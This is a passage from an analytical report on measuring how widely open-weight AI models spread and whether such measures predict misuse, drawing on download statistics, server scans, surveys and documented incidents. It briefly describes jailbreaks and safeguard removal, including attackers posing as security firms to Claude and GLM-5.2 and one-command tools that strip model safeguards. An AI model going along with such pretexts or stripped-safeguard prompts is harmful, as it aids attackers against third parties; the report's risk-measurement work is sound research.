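Most of the published figures come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Its download counter measures requests for files, not people. A model's page can hold dozens of files, so the site counts requests for only one, by default a small settings file. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the count includes requests for information about that file as well as downloads of it. For GGUF, a format designed for home computers, the site counts every file, so someone who downloads ten quantised versions from one page adds ten to the count.

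For datasets, Hugging Face counts everything one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. The documented rules for models include no such limit.

Automated systems inflate download counts. Programmers often run automated tests whenever they change their code, and some of these tests download a small model each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, whose tests download an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. A Hugging Face user asked whether the download counter was broken after a small audio model showed 758 million downloads in a month.

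Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records and counted at most one download per user per day, which gave 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) reports that the public counters added up to 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, about 20 times as many. Longpre and colleagues also found that outdated software kept fetching old models, so they often counted only downloads of models less than a year old.

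Hugging Face's public download totals can fall. A forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), shows the "all-time" count for DeepSeek V4 Pro dropping from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days in June. Hugging Face staff called it a known issue. An analyst who saves the totals daily should treat a fall as a correction and not draw strong conclusions from one day's rise.

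Other factors make the download counts too low. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and some people download from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Hugging Face is not accessible in China, so its counter probably misses most Chinese users of GLM-5.3. Hugging Face also records downloads of repackaged copies under the repackager's name. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly convert other people's models accounted for over 22% of the downloads of recent models.

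yjernite, in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a note for researchers who use Hugging Face data, adds that virtual private networks and rented machines with changing addresses make it hard to tell users apart.

### What the download figures show

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had 942.1 million downloads and Meta's Llama family 476.0 million. DeepSeek had 118.0 million since July 2025, and OpenAI had 79.0 million.

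Small models account for much of Qwen's lead. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all models from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models are easier to run, but programmers also prefer them for automated tests, so these figures exaggerate the difference in human use.

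Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with what they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

relative adoption = model's downloads t days after release / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

Sixty days after release, Z.ai's GLM-5 had 6.6 million downloads and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million. Their scores were 9.07 and 4.09, so GLM-5 was much more popular for its size. But the metric doesn't remove automated downloads, and some of the underlying counts look odd. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days but 16 million before it was 180 days old. An automated system or a change in counting seems a more likely cause of this late surge than new users.

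The choice of models and counting rules can change the answer completely, as three estimates of the Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads show:

| Source | What it counted | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* | Public totals for the 50 most downloaded publishers, all kinds of model, to October 2025 | 5.2% |
| Longpre and colleagues | One download per user per day, all kinds of model, only those created in the year to August 2025 | 17.1% |
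| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, mostly from public totals, to March 2026 | 56% |

The last figure is the most relevant to language-model misuse, but it is also the most exposed to automated downloads of small Qwen models.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to about eleven times their earlier level. A news story on MEXC adds that Qwen downloads rose 135% and developers had built more modified models on Qwen than on the models of four American companies combined.

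These percentages are a poor measure of how many copies people added, because the starting points differ. If DeepSeek had started with 10 million downloads and Qwen with 100 million (both figures are invented), DeepSeek would have gained 100 million and Qwen 135 million.

CAISI later improved the comparison by looking at models of the same age. It reported that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. In Lambert and Brand's data, the Kimi model had 14% as many downloads after 30 days as gpt-oss-120b. CAISI's figure is probably lower because it also counts the smaller and more popular gpt-oss-20b. Analysts should therefore list which versions they count as one model.

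### Modified versions

A derivative is a model made by changing another one. Publishers on Hugging Face can name the original in a tag, which lets analysts count its derivatives. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives reached 69% in February 2026. They left out models with five downloads or fewer and copies that people had only converted for home use.

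Derivatives are a better sign of active interest than downloads, since somebody has to make and publish each one. But the count misses private derivatives and untagged ones, and Lambert and Brand found that spam had distorted it in June 2024. Most derivatives are also unrelated to misuse, so two studies looked for models whose publishers had removed the safeguards.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" in models' names, tags and descriptions. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. These repositories had 43.1 million downloads, not counting 837 with no download figures. By comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

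Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. The labels therefore seem fairly accurate, although the 20 models were not a random sample. Partial answers counted as compliance, and the test did not measure whether the instructions would work. The search terms also included "roleplay", which could bring in models that still have their safeguards.

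SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* covers the same subject by looking at servers, but 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the larger count of published models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, rejecting 30% of them as irrelevant, which suggests that a keyword search alone overcounts. The rest included 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Counting every repository as a separate model would therefore give more than three times the number of originals.

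The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338 after November 2025, when a new tool let people remove a model's safeguards with one command. Previously, removing them took some knowledge of the model's internal workings. Comparing the two studies' totals doesn't measure growth, however, because the studies used different search terms and sorting methods.

Copies make a model harder to withdraw, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, which made 936, has since disappeared from the site. 10a Labs argues that models survive such removals because other people hold copies elsewhere. This is more likely for popular models than for the rest. One publisher's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of about nine each, while the other originals averaged fewer than two, so some may have had none.

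10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. Developers created about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the new tool appeared and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs models with simple commands. Of the programs found, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions. Ease of use may therefore matter more than the number of models available.

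Both studies miss models whose publishers avoid the usual words. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes developers who train models on harmful material or on data with all refusals removed, and these developers don't have to mention either method in the model's name.

### Servers visible from the internet

Researchers can also look for machines that are running models. A scanner sends a request to many internet addresses and records which ones answer the way a particular program would. One such program, Ollama, normally answers only requests from the computer it runs on, but the computer's owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting.

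SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys looked for open Ollama servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and made up 76% of all sightings. If the scans identified servers by internet address, a home computer whose address changes could have been counted several times. About 23,000 is therefore a better estimate than the full count of how many servers were running steadily.

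Other scans got very different numbers. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, from September 2025, identified 10,600 servers with high confidence. Over a quarter were not on Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel a program listens on), so a scan of that port alone would have missed them. Only 1,500 replied to at least one of two test prompts. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public services, but it covered 15 programs, and one machine can run several services. Anyone reporting a scan should always state how long it ran, which programs and ports it covered, and what counted as a server.

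All of these scans miss every computer with Ollama's default setting, which doesn't accept outside connections, as well as most machines behind a home router or company firewall and any running a program the scanner doesn't recognise. If one steady server in 100 is open to the internet, the 23,000 found imply a total of 2.3 million, and if one in 1,000 is open, the total is 23 million. Nobody knows the true share, and it is probably not the same for all users, since careful criminals are less likely to leave a server open than careless hobbyists are.

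Scans are more useful for finding out what people run. In the SentinelLABS data, 72% of the quantised models used 4 bits, and models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size. The three leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all well behind the best models of the time. At least 201 servers had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. This count is a minimum because the scan could read only some servers' instructions and could not detect modified weights.

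Almost half of the servers listed tool use, such as running code or calling other programs, among their models' capabilities. Strangers may be able to use an open server without paying or identifying themselves. One careless owner can therefore give many people access, so the number of servers does not show how many people use them.

### Surveying a whole field

Download counts and scans are of little use for specialised models that few people run. Epoch AI instead surveyed the availability of biological models, such as those that design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. It searched academic databases for papers published since September 2024 and got about 34,000 results. It used language models to remove irrelevant papers and extract details of each AI model from the rest. Researchers manually checked 72 notable models and every report of safeguards.

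The final database has 1,196 models. These categories overlap:

| What the developers made available | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Code to run the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Code to train the model | 28% |
| Weights | 23% |
| Access through an API only | 3.8% |

The 23% figure may understate how many of these models outsiders could run. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights, so someone with the training code and data could often afford to recreate one, though it would take an expert. The published percentages don't show how many models come with both code and data.

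Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards. The share was 95% among leading general-purpose language models and 1.4% among all the others. The low overall share is less alarming because many of the models have little potential for harm. Models for protein engineering and small-molecule design make up about half the database, and the category for predicting pathogen properties is smaller.

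Developers made 253 of the survey's 1,196 models by fine-tuning an earlier model, and 58 of those started from the protein model ESM-2. Safeguards in a popular base model could therefore affect many later models, if the safeguards survived fine-tuning.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little information about models that drug companies keep to themselves. It also had to leave out papers it could get only by buying them individually. Epoch AI's database counts models rather than the people who use them, so a model that nobody has used since its publication counts as much as ESM-2.

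### What developers and hosts know

A company that runs a model can count accounts, requests and tokens, but outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, can check its figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Even the company running a model can't count people exactly, because one person may have several accounts and a whole office may share one. A user count, which some laws use as a criterion, therefore needs a definition of "user" and a time period.

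According to WYSU (2026), each host of an open-weight model can see only its own users, and developers can't monitor what people ask models they run on their own computers. Hugging Face has more data on downloads than it makes public. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that shows organisations the downloads of each of their own models, but outsiders can't get the same detail.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, gives a partial view of hosted use. It supplied Lambert and Brand with monthly token counts for its ten most used open-weight models. Hosted use can grow quickly without a comparable number of downloads, as it did for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% of those tokens by January.

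Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August, but this may only mean that its models had dropped out of the top ten. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a general measure because its users are not typical and it favours models that have no API elsewhere. Lambert and Brand, however, say that the available usage data broadly agree with downloads. That may be true of national trends, but the Xiaomi case shows that usage and downloads can differ widely for a single model.

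### From downloads to running copies

A download count can still give a rough range for the number of copies in use. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which can run on one good gaming card, had 12.7 million downloads in its first 60 days, according to Lambert and Brand. The estimate needs four assumptions:

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads that represent separate users | 5% | 50% | The site-wide ratio is about one in 20, but automated tests favour smaller models |
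| Multiplier for users who got the model elsewhere | 1.2 | 4 | Guess, to allow for repackaged copies and Chinese sites |
| Share of users still running it | 10% | 50% | Guess |
| Machines per remaining user | 1 | 2 | Guess, to allow for companies that copy it |

Multiplying each column by the download count gives:

- low: 12,700,000 × 0.05 × 1.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 76,200 copies
- high: 12,700,000 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 25,400,000 copies

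The high figure is 333 times the low one. The four assumptions are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the plausible range is narrower. If the errors are independent, an analyst can take the logarithm of high divided by low for each row, square the four results, add them, and take the square root. Converting back from logarithms gives a 23-fold range. This range runs from about 290,000 to 6.7 million copies when centred on the geometric mean of the high and low figures.

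The share of separate users causes most of the uncertainty. If Hugging Face published that figure for each model, the range would shrink to about eightfold.

A model can't have more hosts than there are machines with enough memory to run it, and this limit is much stricter for large models. GLM-5 had 8.1 million downloads in 90 days. If each had gone to a separate server with eight H200s, the setup that GLM-5.3 needs at 8 bits, the processors would have cost about $2 trillion at early-2025 prices. Nearly all of those downloads must have been repeats, automated requests or copies that nobody ran at full size.

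## Testing whether the measurements predict spread and misuse

Deployability scores can serve as a warning only if models with high scores later spread further or do more harm than models with low ones. Nobody seems to have published a proper test of this for AI models. Security researchers have tested similar scores for software flaws, and their method is a useful guide.

### What a valid test needs

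The analyst has to record the scores before anyone knows the outcome, because misuse can change some of the measurements. If a news report links a model to an attack, readers will download the model, and a download count taken afterwards will seem to have predicted the attack.

The test also needs a precise outcome and a time limit. "Misuse" could mean a forum post about an attack, an attempted attack or a successful one. A usable definition might count a model as misused if, within 12 months of its release, a court, police force or security company publicly names it as a tool in a successful data theft.

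The sample has to include models that nobody misused. Suppose that 18 of 20 misused models fit on one gaming graphics card, but so do 900 of the 1,000 models on offer. The share is 90% in both groups, so knowing whether a model fits on one card doesn't help predict whether it will be misused.

Deployability must also improve on a forecast from capability alone. Large models tend to be both more capable and harder to run, so an analyst who ignores capability could miss a real effect of deployability or find a false one. One way to include both is to fit this formula to one year's models:

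log-odds of misuse = a + b × capability + c × deployability

The analyst then checks whether it forecasts the next year's misuse better than a formula with capability alone.

Predictions about spread are easier to test than predictions about misuse because there is more data on spread. For example, an analyst could use memory requirements to predict how many servers a scan will find running each model six months later. The prediction could well fail, because GLM-5 had slightly more downloads in its first 60 days than Qwen3.5-4B, which needs far less memory.

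### A precedent from cybersecurity

Companies have far more software flaws than they can fix, so they need to know which ones attackers are likely to use. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). For every published flaw, EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days.

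The forecast uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, the company that made the software, and whether anyone has published code to exploit it. The data on outcomes come from security companies' sensors and decoy machines around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, they detected attempts, successful or not, to exploit 12,243 flaws, about 6% of those published.

Jacobs and colleagues trained the system on data up to 31 October 2022. They then scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December and compared the scores with the attacks of the next 30 days. They measured two things:

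- Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers went on to target.
- Coverage is the share of targeted flaws that the system had flagged.

At a cut-off of 0.36, EPSS flagged 3.5% of all flaws, with an efficiency of 78.5% and a coverage of 67.8%. A lower cut-off raises coverage but produces more false alarms.

They also compared EPSS with the usual severity score, which rates how bad a flaw is, much as a capability test rates how dangerous a model could be. A company that fixed every flaw rated high or critical would have fixed 82% of the flaws that were attacked, but it would have had to fix 58% of all published flaws. With EPSS, it could have fixed the same share of attacked flaws by fixing only 7% of all published flaws.

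The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities themselves are. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if an attack happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. EPSS scored 0.0162. Because attacks are rare, a forecaster who gave every flaw the average chance of about 4% would also have scored low, at 0.040. EPSS's score was about 60% lower than that.

Metasploit is a free program that packages exploits so that people can use them without writing their own. Of the flaws with a Metasploit package, 60.5% came under attack within the 30 days, compared with about 4% of all flaws. Ease of use was therefore associated with misuse, but may not have caused it. People tend to write packages for flaws that already interest attackers, and the sensors cannot distinguish criminal attacks from researchers' tests of the package. Flaws with a package also made up only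 15% of those attacked.

EPSS has kept improving. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version released in June 2026 scored 0.633, while the previous version scored 0.514 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect forecast would score 1. Outsiders can't rebuild the system to check it because its makers don't share the underlying data or model, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out. EPSS also doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do.

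An accurate score can still come too late to serve as a warning. In *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, Netzer (2026) followed 22 software flaws that the US government added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median change in the EPSS score was 121 times larger after the listing than before it. Netzer's company sells a competing product, and a sample of only exploited flaws can't be used to measure how often EPSS raises false alarms. The version of EPSS that Jacobs and colleagues describe also uses the government's list as an input, so some rise after a listing is automatic. Still, anyone testing deployability scores should keep a dated copy of each score and evaluate only that copy.

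A deployability test would have far fewer cases than EPSS had, so a single incident could reverse the result. Suppose attackers misuse two of ten models in a year. A forecaster who considers only capability gives each model a 20% chance of misuse, for a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). A second forecaster also considers deployability and gives three models a 60% chance and the other seven 5%. If both misused models are among the three, the second forecaster scores 0.07. If only one is, the second forecaster scores 0.18, which is worse than the first.

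### Sexual deepfakes

The link between easy access and harm is clearest for sexual images of real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, 96% of which targeted women. Many of the descriptions indicated that the variants were meant for making sexual images without consent. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times, an average of about 430 times each, though download counts can overstate how many people downloaded them.

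The usual way to make a variant, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file. It takes as few as 20 pictures of the victim, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Assuming such a card rents for $0.50 an hour, the computing costs about 13 cents. Both sites' rules forbid these variants, but they appeared there anyway.

The study could count only variants of open-weight models, because nobody can upload a variant of a closed model to Civitai. It therefore does not show that abusers prefer open-weight models. It also counts tools rather than images or victims, and one popular variant may do more damage than many unused ones.

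In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that offenders who make sexual images of children choose open models because they can run them offline, where there are few opportunities for moderation. Police could test this by recording which programs they find on seized computers and whether the images came from a local model or a hosted service.

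### Cyberattacks

About a week after GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Some had got it to explain how to get around its own limits, and others had told it that they wanted to protect their company from attacks. A ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals who used to buy jailbreak prompts, stolen API keys or purpose-built criminal models could now run GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

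Forum posts are evidence of interest, but they don't show that attacks took place. In the same article, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said that much of the AI-generated malware found in real use was not very good, and that criminals were not yet skilled enough to do what they wanted.

In the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, AI agents mapped 21 systems in four days, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The Israeli company Dream discovered the attack. Ynet's *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026) lists the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency among the targets. Experts suspected Chinese hackers, but neither Taiwan nor Dream confirmed where the attack came from.

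The hackers in this case used open-source agent software such as OpenClaw, which gives a model tools and a list of steps to carry out. This software can work with closed hosted models as well as downloaded weights. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that eight AI models were involved and calls the tool fully open source. The case is evidence about open-weight models, as which it is often cited, only if investigators identify the models as open-weight. Some experts called the attack fully autonomous, while Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of AI agents and conventional hacking.

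The best-documented attacks used closed models. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same product against about 30 targets and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The group had told Claude that it worked for a security company, much the same trick that forum users later tried on GLM-5.2, but with Claude, Anthropic could then close the group's accounts.

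Google described an intermediate case, also in November 2025. Russian military hackers had infected Ukrainian computers with malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, to write its commands. The malware sent its requests to a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, not one the hackers ran themselves, so a host could have cut off its access.

| Case | Model and access | Result | Who reported it |
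|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Claude, hosted by its developer | At least 17 victims | The developer |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Claude, hosted by its developer | About 30 targets, a few breached | The developer |
| Malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Open-weight Qwen, on another company's servers | Model wrote commands for the malware | Google |
| Attack on Taiwan, July 2026 | Open-source agents; models need identifying | 85 accounts, 2,500 records | A security company |
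| Forum discussions, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, local use possible | No specific attack | Security consultants |

Five cases are far too few to establish that closed models are the bigger problem, although these cases suggest it. They may also overrepresent closed models, because in the first two the company that reported the misuse also ran the model and could read the requests (see the last column).

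### Biological and chemical harm

For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence beyond tests of what models know comes from experiments with human participants and from expert judgement. The early experiments by RAND and OpenAI found no significant advantage from using a language model, but they measured plans, not laboratory work, and didn't compare open-weight models with closed ones. A trial of deployability would need to make that comparison, for example by giving one group a hosted model with its safeguards and another group a downloaded model without them, then setting both the same harmless laboratory task.

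*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses expert judgement to assess how wars that don't involve great powers might affect the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI spreads. It divides that harm into the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the severity of the result, and considers how such wars might affect each. It concludes that more of these wars would probably increase the expected harm, though this is least certain for biological attacks. Because this is a reasoned opinion, it can suggest what to measure but can't confirm that a measurement predicts spread or misuse.

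Waiting for attacks would be a slow way to test deployability metrics, even apart from the harm they would do. Suppose that large biological attacks happen on average once in 20 years, and that widely available models double the rate. The chance of five years without an attack would be 78% at the old rate and 61% at the new one, so five years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the models had made no difference.

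### Why hosted misuse is easier to see

Providers can publish the misuse they see on their own services, but someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home leaves no record with any provider. Investigators may find traces on a victim's network or a seized computer, but these often won't show which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

The following invented numbers show how this can reverse a ranking:

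| | Closed hosted model | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases of misuse | 100 | 300 |
| Share that anyone detects | 50% | 5% |
| Share of detected cases traced to the model | 90% | 40% |
| Published cases | 45 | 6 |

The open-weight model has three times as many actual cases but fewer than a seventh as many published ones.

An analyst who knew both percentages could correct for them by dividing the number of published cases by each. In practice, analysts have to guess the percentages, and the estimate depends heavily on the guess. If the detection rate for the open-weight model might be anywhere from 2% to 20%, its six published cases could represent as many as 750 actual cases or as few as 75. That would be far more than the closed model's total at 750, but fewer at 75.

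Other distortions are harder to adjust for. Providers choose what to publish, so a company that investigates thoroughly and reports honestly looks worse than one that never checks. Developers of closed models have a commercial reason to draw attention to the misuse of open models, and security companies gain customers when threats seem new. A famous model is also more likely to appear in a headline than an obscure one used in the same way.

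The best remedy is to collect data on outcomes from the targets of misuse. EPSS does this with sensors that record attacks on decoy machines, whatever tool the attacker used. Researchers could similarly take a random sample of hacked companies or reported deepfakes and try to identify the model used in each case, recording "unknown" when they can't. Even if most of the answers were "unknown", the result would show how little we can learn from the published cases.

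Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors detect only attacks they are programmed to recognise, and mostly monitor machines exposed to the public internet. A sensor that identified AI-assisted attacks by patterns typical of a few well-known models would miss attacks made with a heavily modified model.

### Whether skill, materials or intent matter more

Sceptics argue that lack of access to a model rarely stops an attack. Baker's remark about criminals' skill is one version of this argument. In the 1990s, for example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. If 1,000 people have the skill, materials and intent for some attack and all of them can already get a suitable model, making the model cheaper will increase the number of users but not the number of attackers.

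CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and cites a warning that many claims rest on worst-case scenarios, not demonstrated use. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* adds that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, accessible and reliable.

This preference is a reason to measure deployability, which mostly covers how cheap and accessible a model is. Deployability may predict which model a group chooses even if it doesn't predict how many people the group harms. Some terrorists already use AI. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews with former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. The group has used it in combat and in its daily operations.

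Skill is also a less fixed limit than it seems, because experts can build their skill into tools for others to use. Few Metasploit users could write all of its exploits. Similarly, anyone given Epoch AI's finished Firefox set-up would avoid most of the cost of building an attack. Experts can't share a laboratory or a supply of toxin by sending a file.

If sceptics are right about materials, deployability should predict deepfakes well, cyberattacks moderately and biological attacks hardly at all. A test that combined all three would hide these differences.

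### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

People who defend computers can download the same models as people who attack them. Z.ai used its GLM models to find over 1,000 flaws of critical or high severity, and Axios reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model if their maintainers asked. If defenders use a model more than attackers do, greater deployability could reduce harm.

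Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list six factors that determine whether AI favours attackers or defenders: who can get access to a model, how it spreads, how capable it is, how easily people can adapt it, its safeguards, and the society around it. They call the overall balance unclear and disputed, and say one system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. But they think attackers generally have the easier job, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to coordinate many people and cover every system.

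Finding flaws faster will not help much if companies can't fix them faster, and repairs are slow. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. At that rate, about half of today's flaws would still be open after four months. A quarter of the companies fixed less than 6.6% a month, which would leave more than half open after ten months. By comparison, GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took about 12 hours.

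These figures date from 2022 and may overstate the danger, since sensible companies fix their worst flaws first and AI can now write many of the repairs. Browsers also update automatically, unlike much of the software inside companies. Defenders are therefore likely to gain most where one organisation can repair everyone's copy at once.

Defenders gain much less from downloadable models when the threat is deepfakes. If someone trains a variant on a woman's pictures, she gains nothing from being able to download it. Detection programs may help a website remove the deepfakes, but often only after other people have seen them.

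Whether a test can detect any benefit to defenders depends on the outcome it measures. EPSS counts attempted attacks, which could rise even while successful ones fall. A test of deployability would be more informative if it counted successful attacks, and it would need to compare software that defenders had scanned with similar software that they had not.

### Whether convenience matters more than weights

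Most people who want help from AI, including criminals, may use a hosted chatbot. Hosted models are fast, need no hardware and are often better than anything a person can run at home. They can also be dangerous. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The office tested what the chatbots would write, but not whether a terrorist could carry out the plans.

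If misuse depends mainly on convenience, an index based on memory and file sizes will fail to predict most of it. Measuring access in full would partly fix this. Solaiman and colleagues' framework already includes chat windows and other aids to usability, so a closed service can score high on access and zero on users' control of the weights. The access score should predict how many people try to misuse a model, and the weights score should predict how many can continue after someone tries to stop them.

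Account bans offer a way to test this. When a provider closes a criminal group's accounts, the group can give up, open new accounts, or switch to an open-weight model. If most groups switch, the availability of open weights matters even though the first attacks used a hosted service. If most open new accounts, stricter identity checks would do more good than limits on downloads. Providers could help by sharing what they know about banned groups with investigators, who sometimes see the same group again on a victim's network.

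### Nine predictions about the first major attack

One public test is already under way. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. Harvard's Belfer Center published them on 15 October 2026. A pre-mortem is an analysis of the likely causes of an imagined failure, and this one focuses on the choices of developers, distributors and governments.

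The predictions meet two of the conditions for a valid test. The researchers published them before the event and specified what would count as the event. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same figures.

Casper also told Pazzanese that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This prediction is useful to governments, but it is a weak test of deployability because it would be right whichever of the two the attackers used. It would be wrong only if they used a well-safeguarded closed model, and few people would describe a model that way after it had been used in a disaster.

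The first attack will also be only one case. Suppose one theory gives an 80% chance that it will involve an open-weight model, and a rival theory gives 50%. If it does involve one, someone who thought the theories equally likely should raise the first theory's probability from 50% to 62%. An event that may have killed dozens of people would therefore provide only modest evidence for the first theory. If no such attack happens, predictions about how it would unfold can't be tested.

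Forecasters could learn faster by making the same predictions about smaller attacks. Including attacks that cause at least $1 million in damage would give them more cases sooner, some of which would involve no AI. The results might not apply to the largest attacks, whose planners would probably have more money and patience, but they would provide a record for judging deployability scores.

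## Combining the measurements and using them in decisions

The measurements give an analyst a capability score, a list of access routes, hardware needs, costs, a lag and a rough count of copies for each model. A government or a company's board usually wants a single answer to a question such as whether to publish the weights. The analyst can average the measurements into an index, set them side by side in a profile, or judge each model by the easiest route it gives someone to cause the harm.

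### What an average can hide

A weighted index gives each measurement a score, multiplies it by a weight that reflects its importance, and adds up the results. These are invented scores out of ten for the earlier browser attack, with equal weights:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of getting started | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Affordability | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Freedom from outside control | 0 | 8 | 10 |
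| Ability to exploit browser flaws | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| **Average** | **6.5** | **6.5** | **6.5** |

The ability row is the least arbitrary. Each value is the model's ExploitBench score divided by ten and rounded, except the 1 for Qwen3.8-27B, which is a guess because nobody seems to have published a score for it.

The index rates the three models as equally worrying, but the average doesn't show two facts that could each determine what a government should do. OpenAI can close an attacker's GPT-5.6 Sol account at any time, and Qwen3.8-27B may be unable to build an exploit.

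Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on which weights are chosen. If freedom from control gets 40% of the weight and the other rows get 20% each, Qwen3.8-27B comes first with 7.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes last with 5.2. If ability gets the 40% instead, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first with 6.8 and Qwen3.8-27B comes last with 5.4.

Multiplying the scores prevents a high score in one row from making up for a zero in another. But GPT-5.6 Sol would then get a total of zero, even though criminals have misused closed models through ordinary accounts.

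An index is still useful for sorting a long list. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and nobody can test them all. An analyst could use a rough index to choose a few hundred for closer study, as long as they publish the separate scores and weights.

### The profile of the three models

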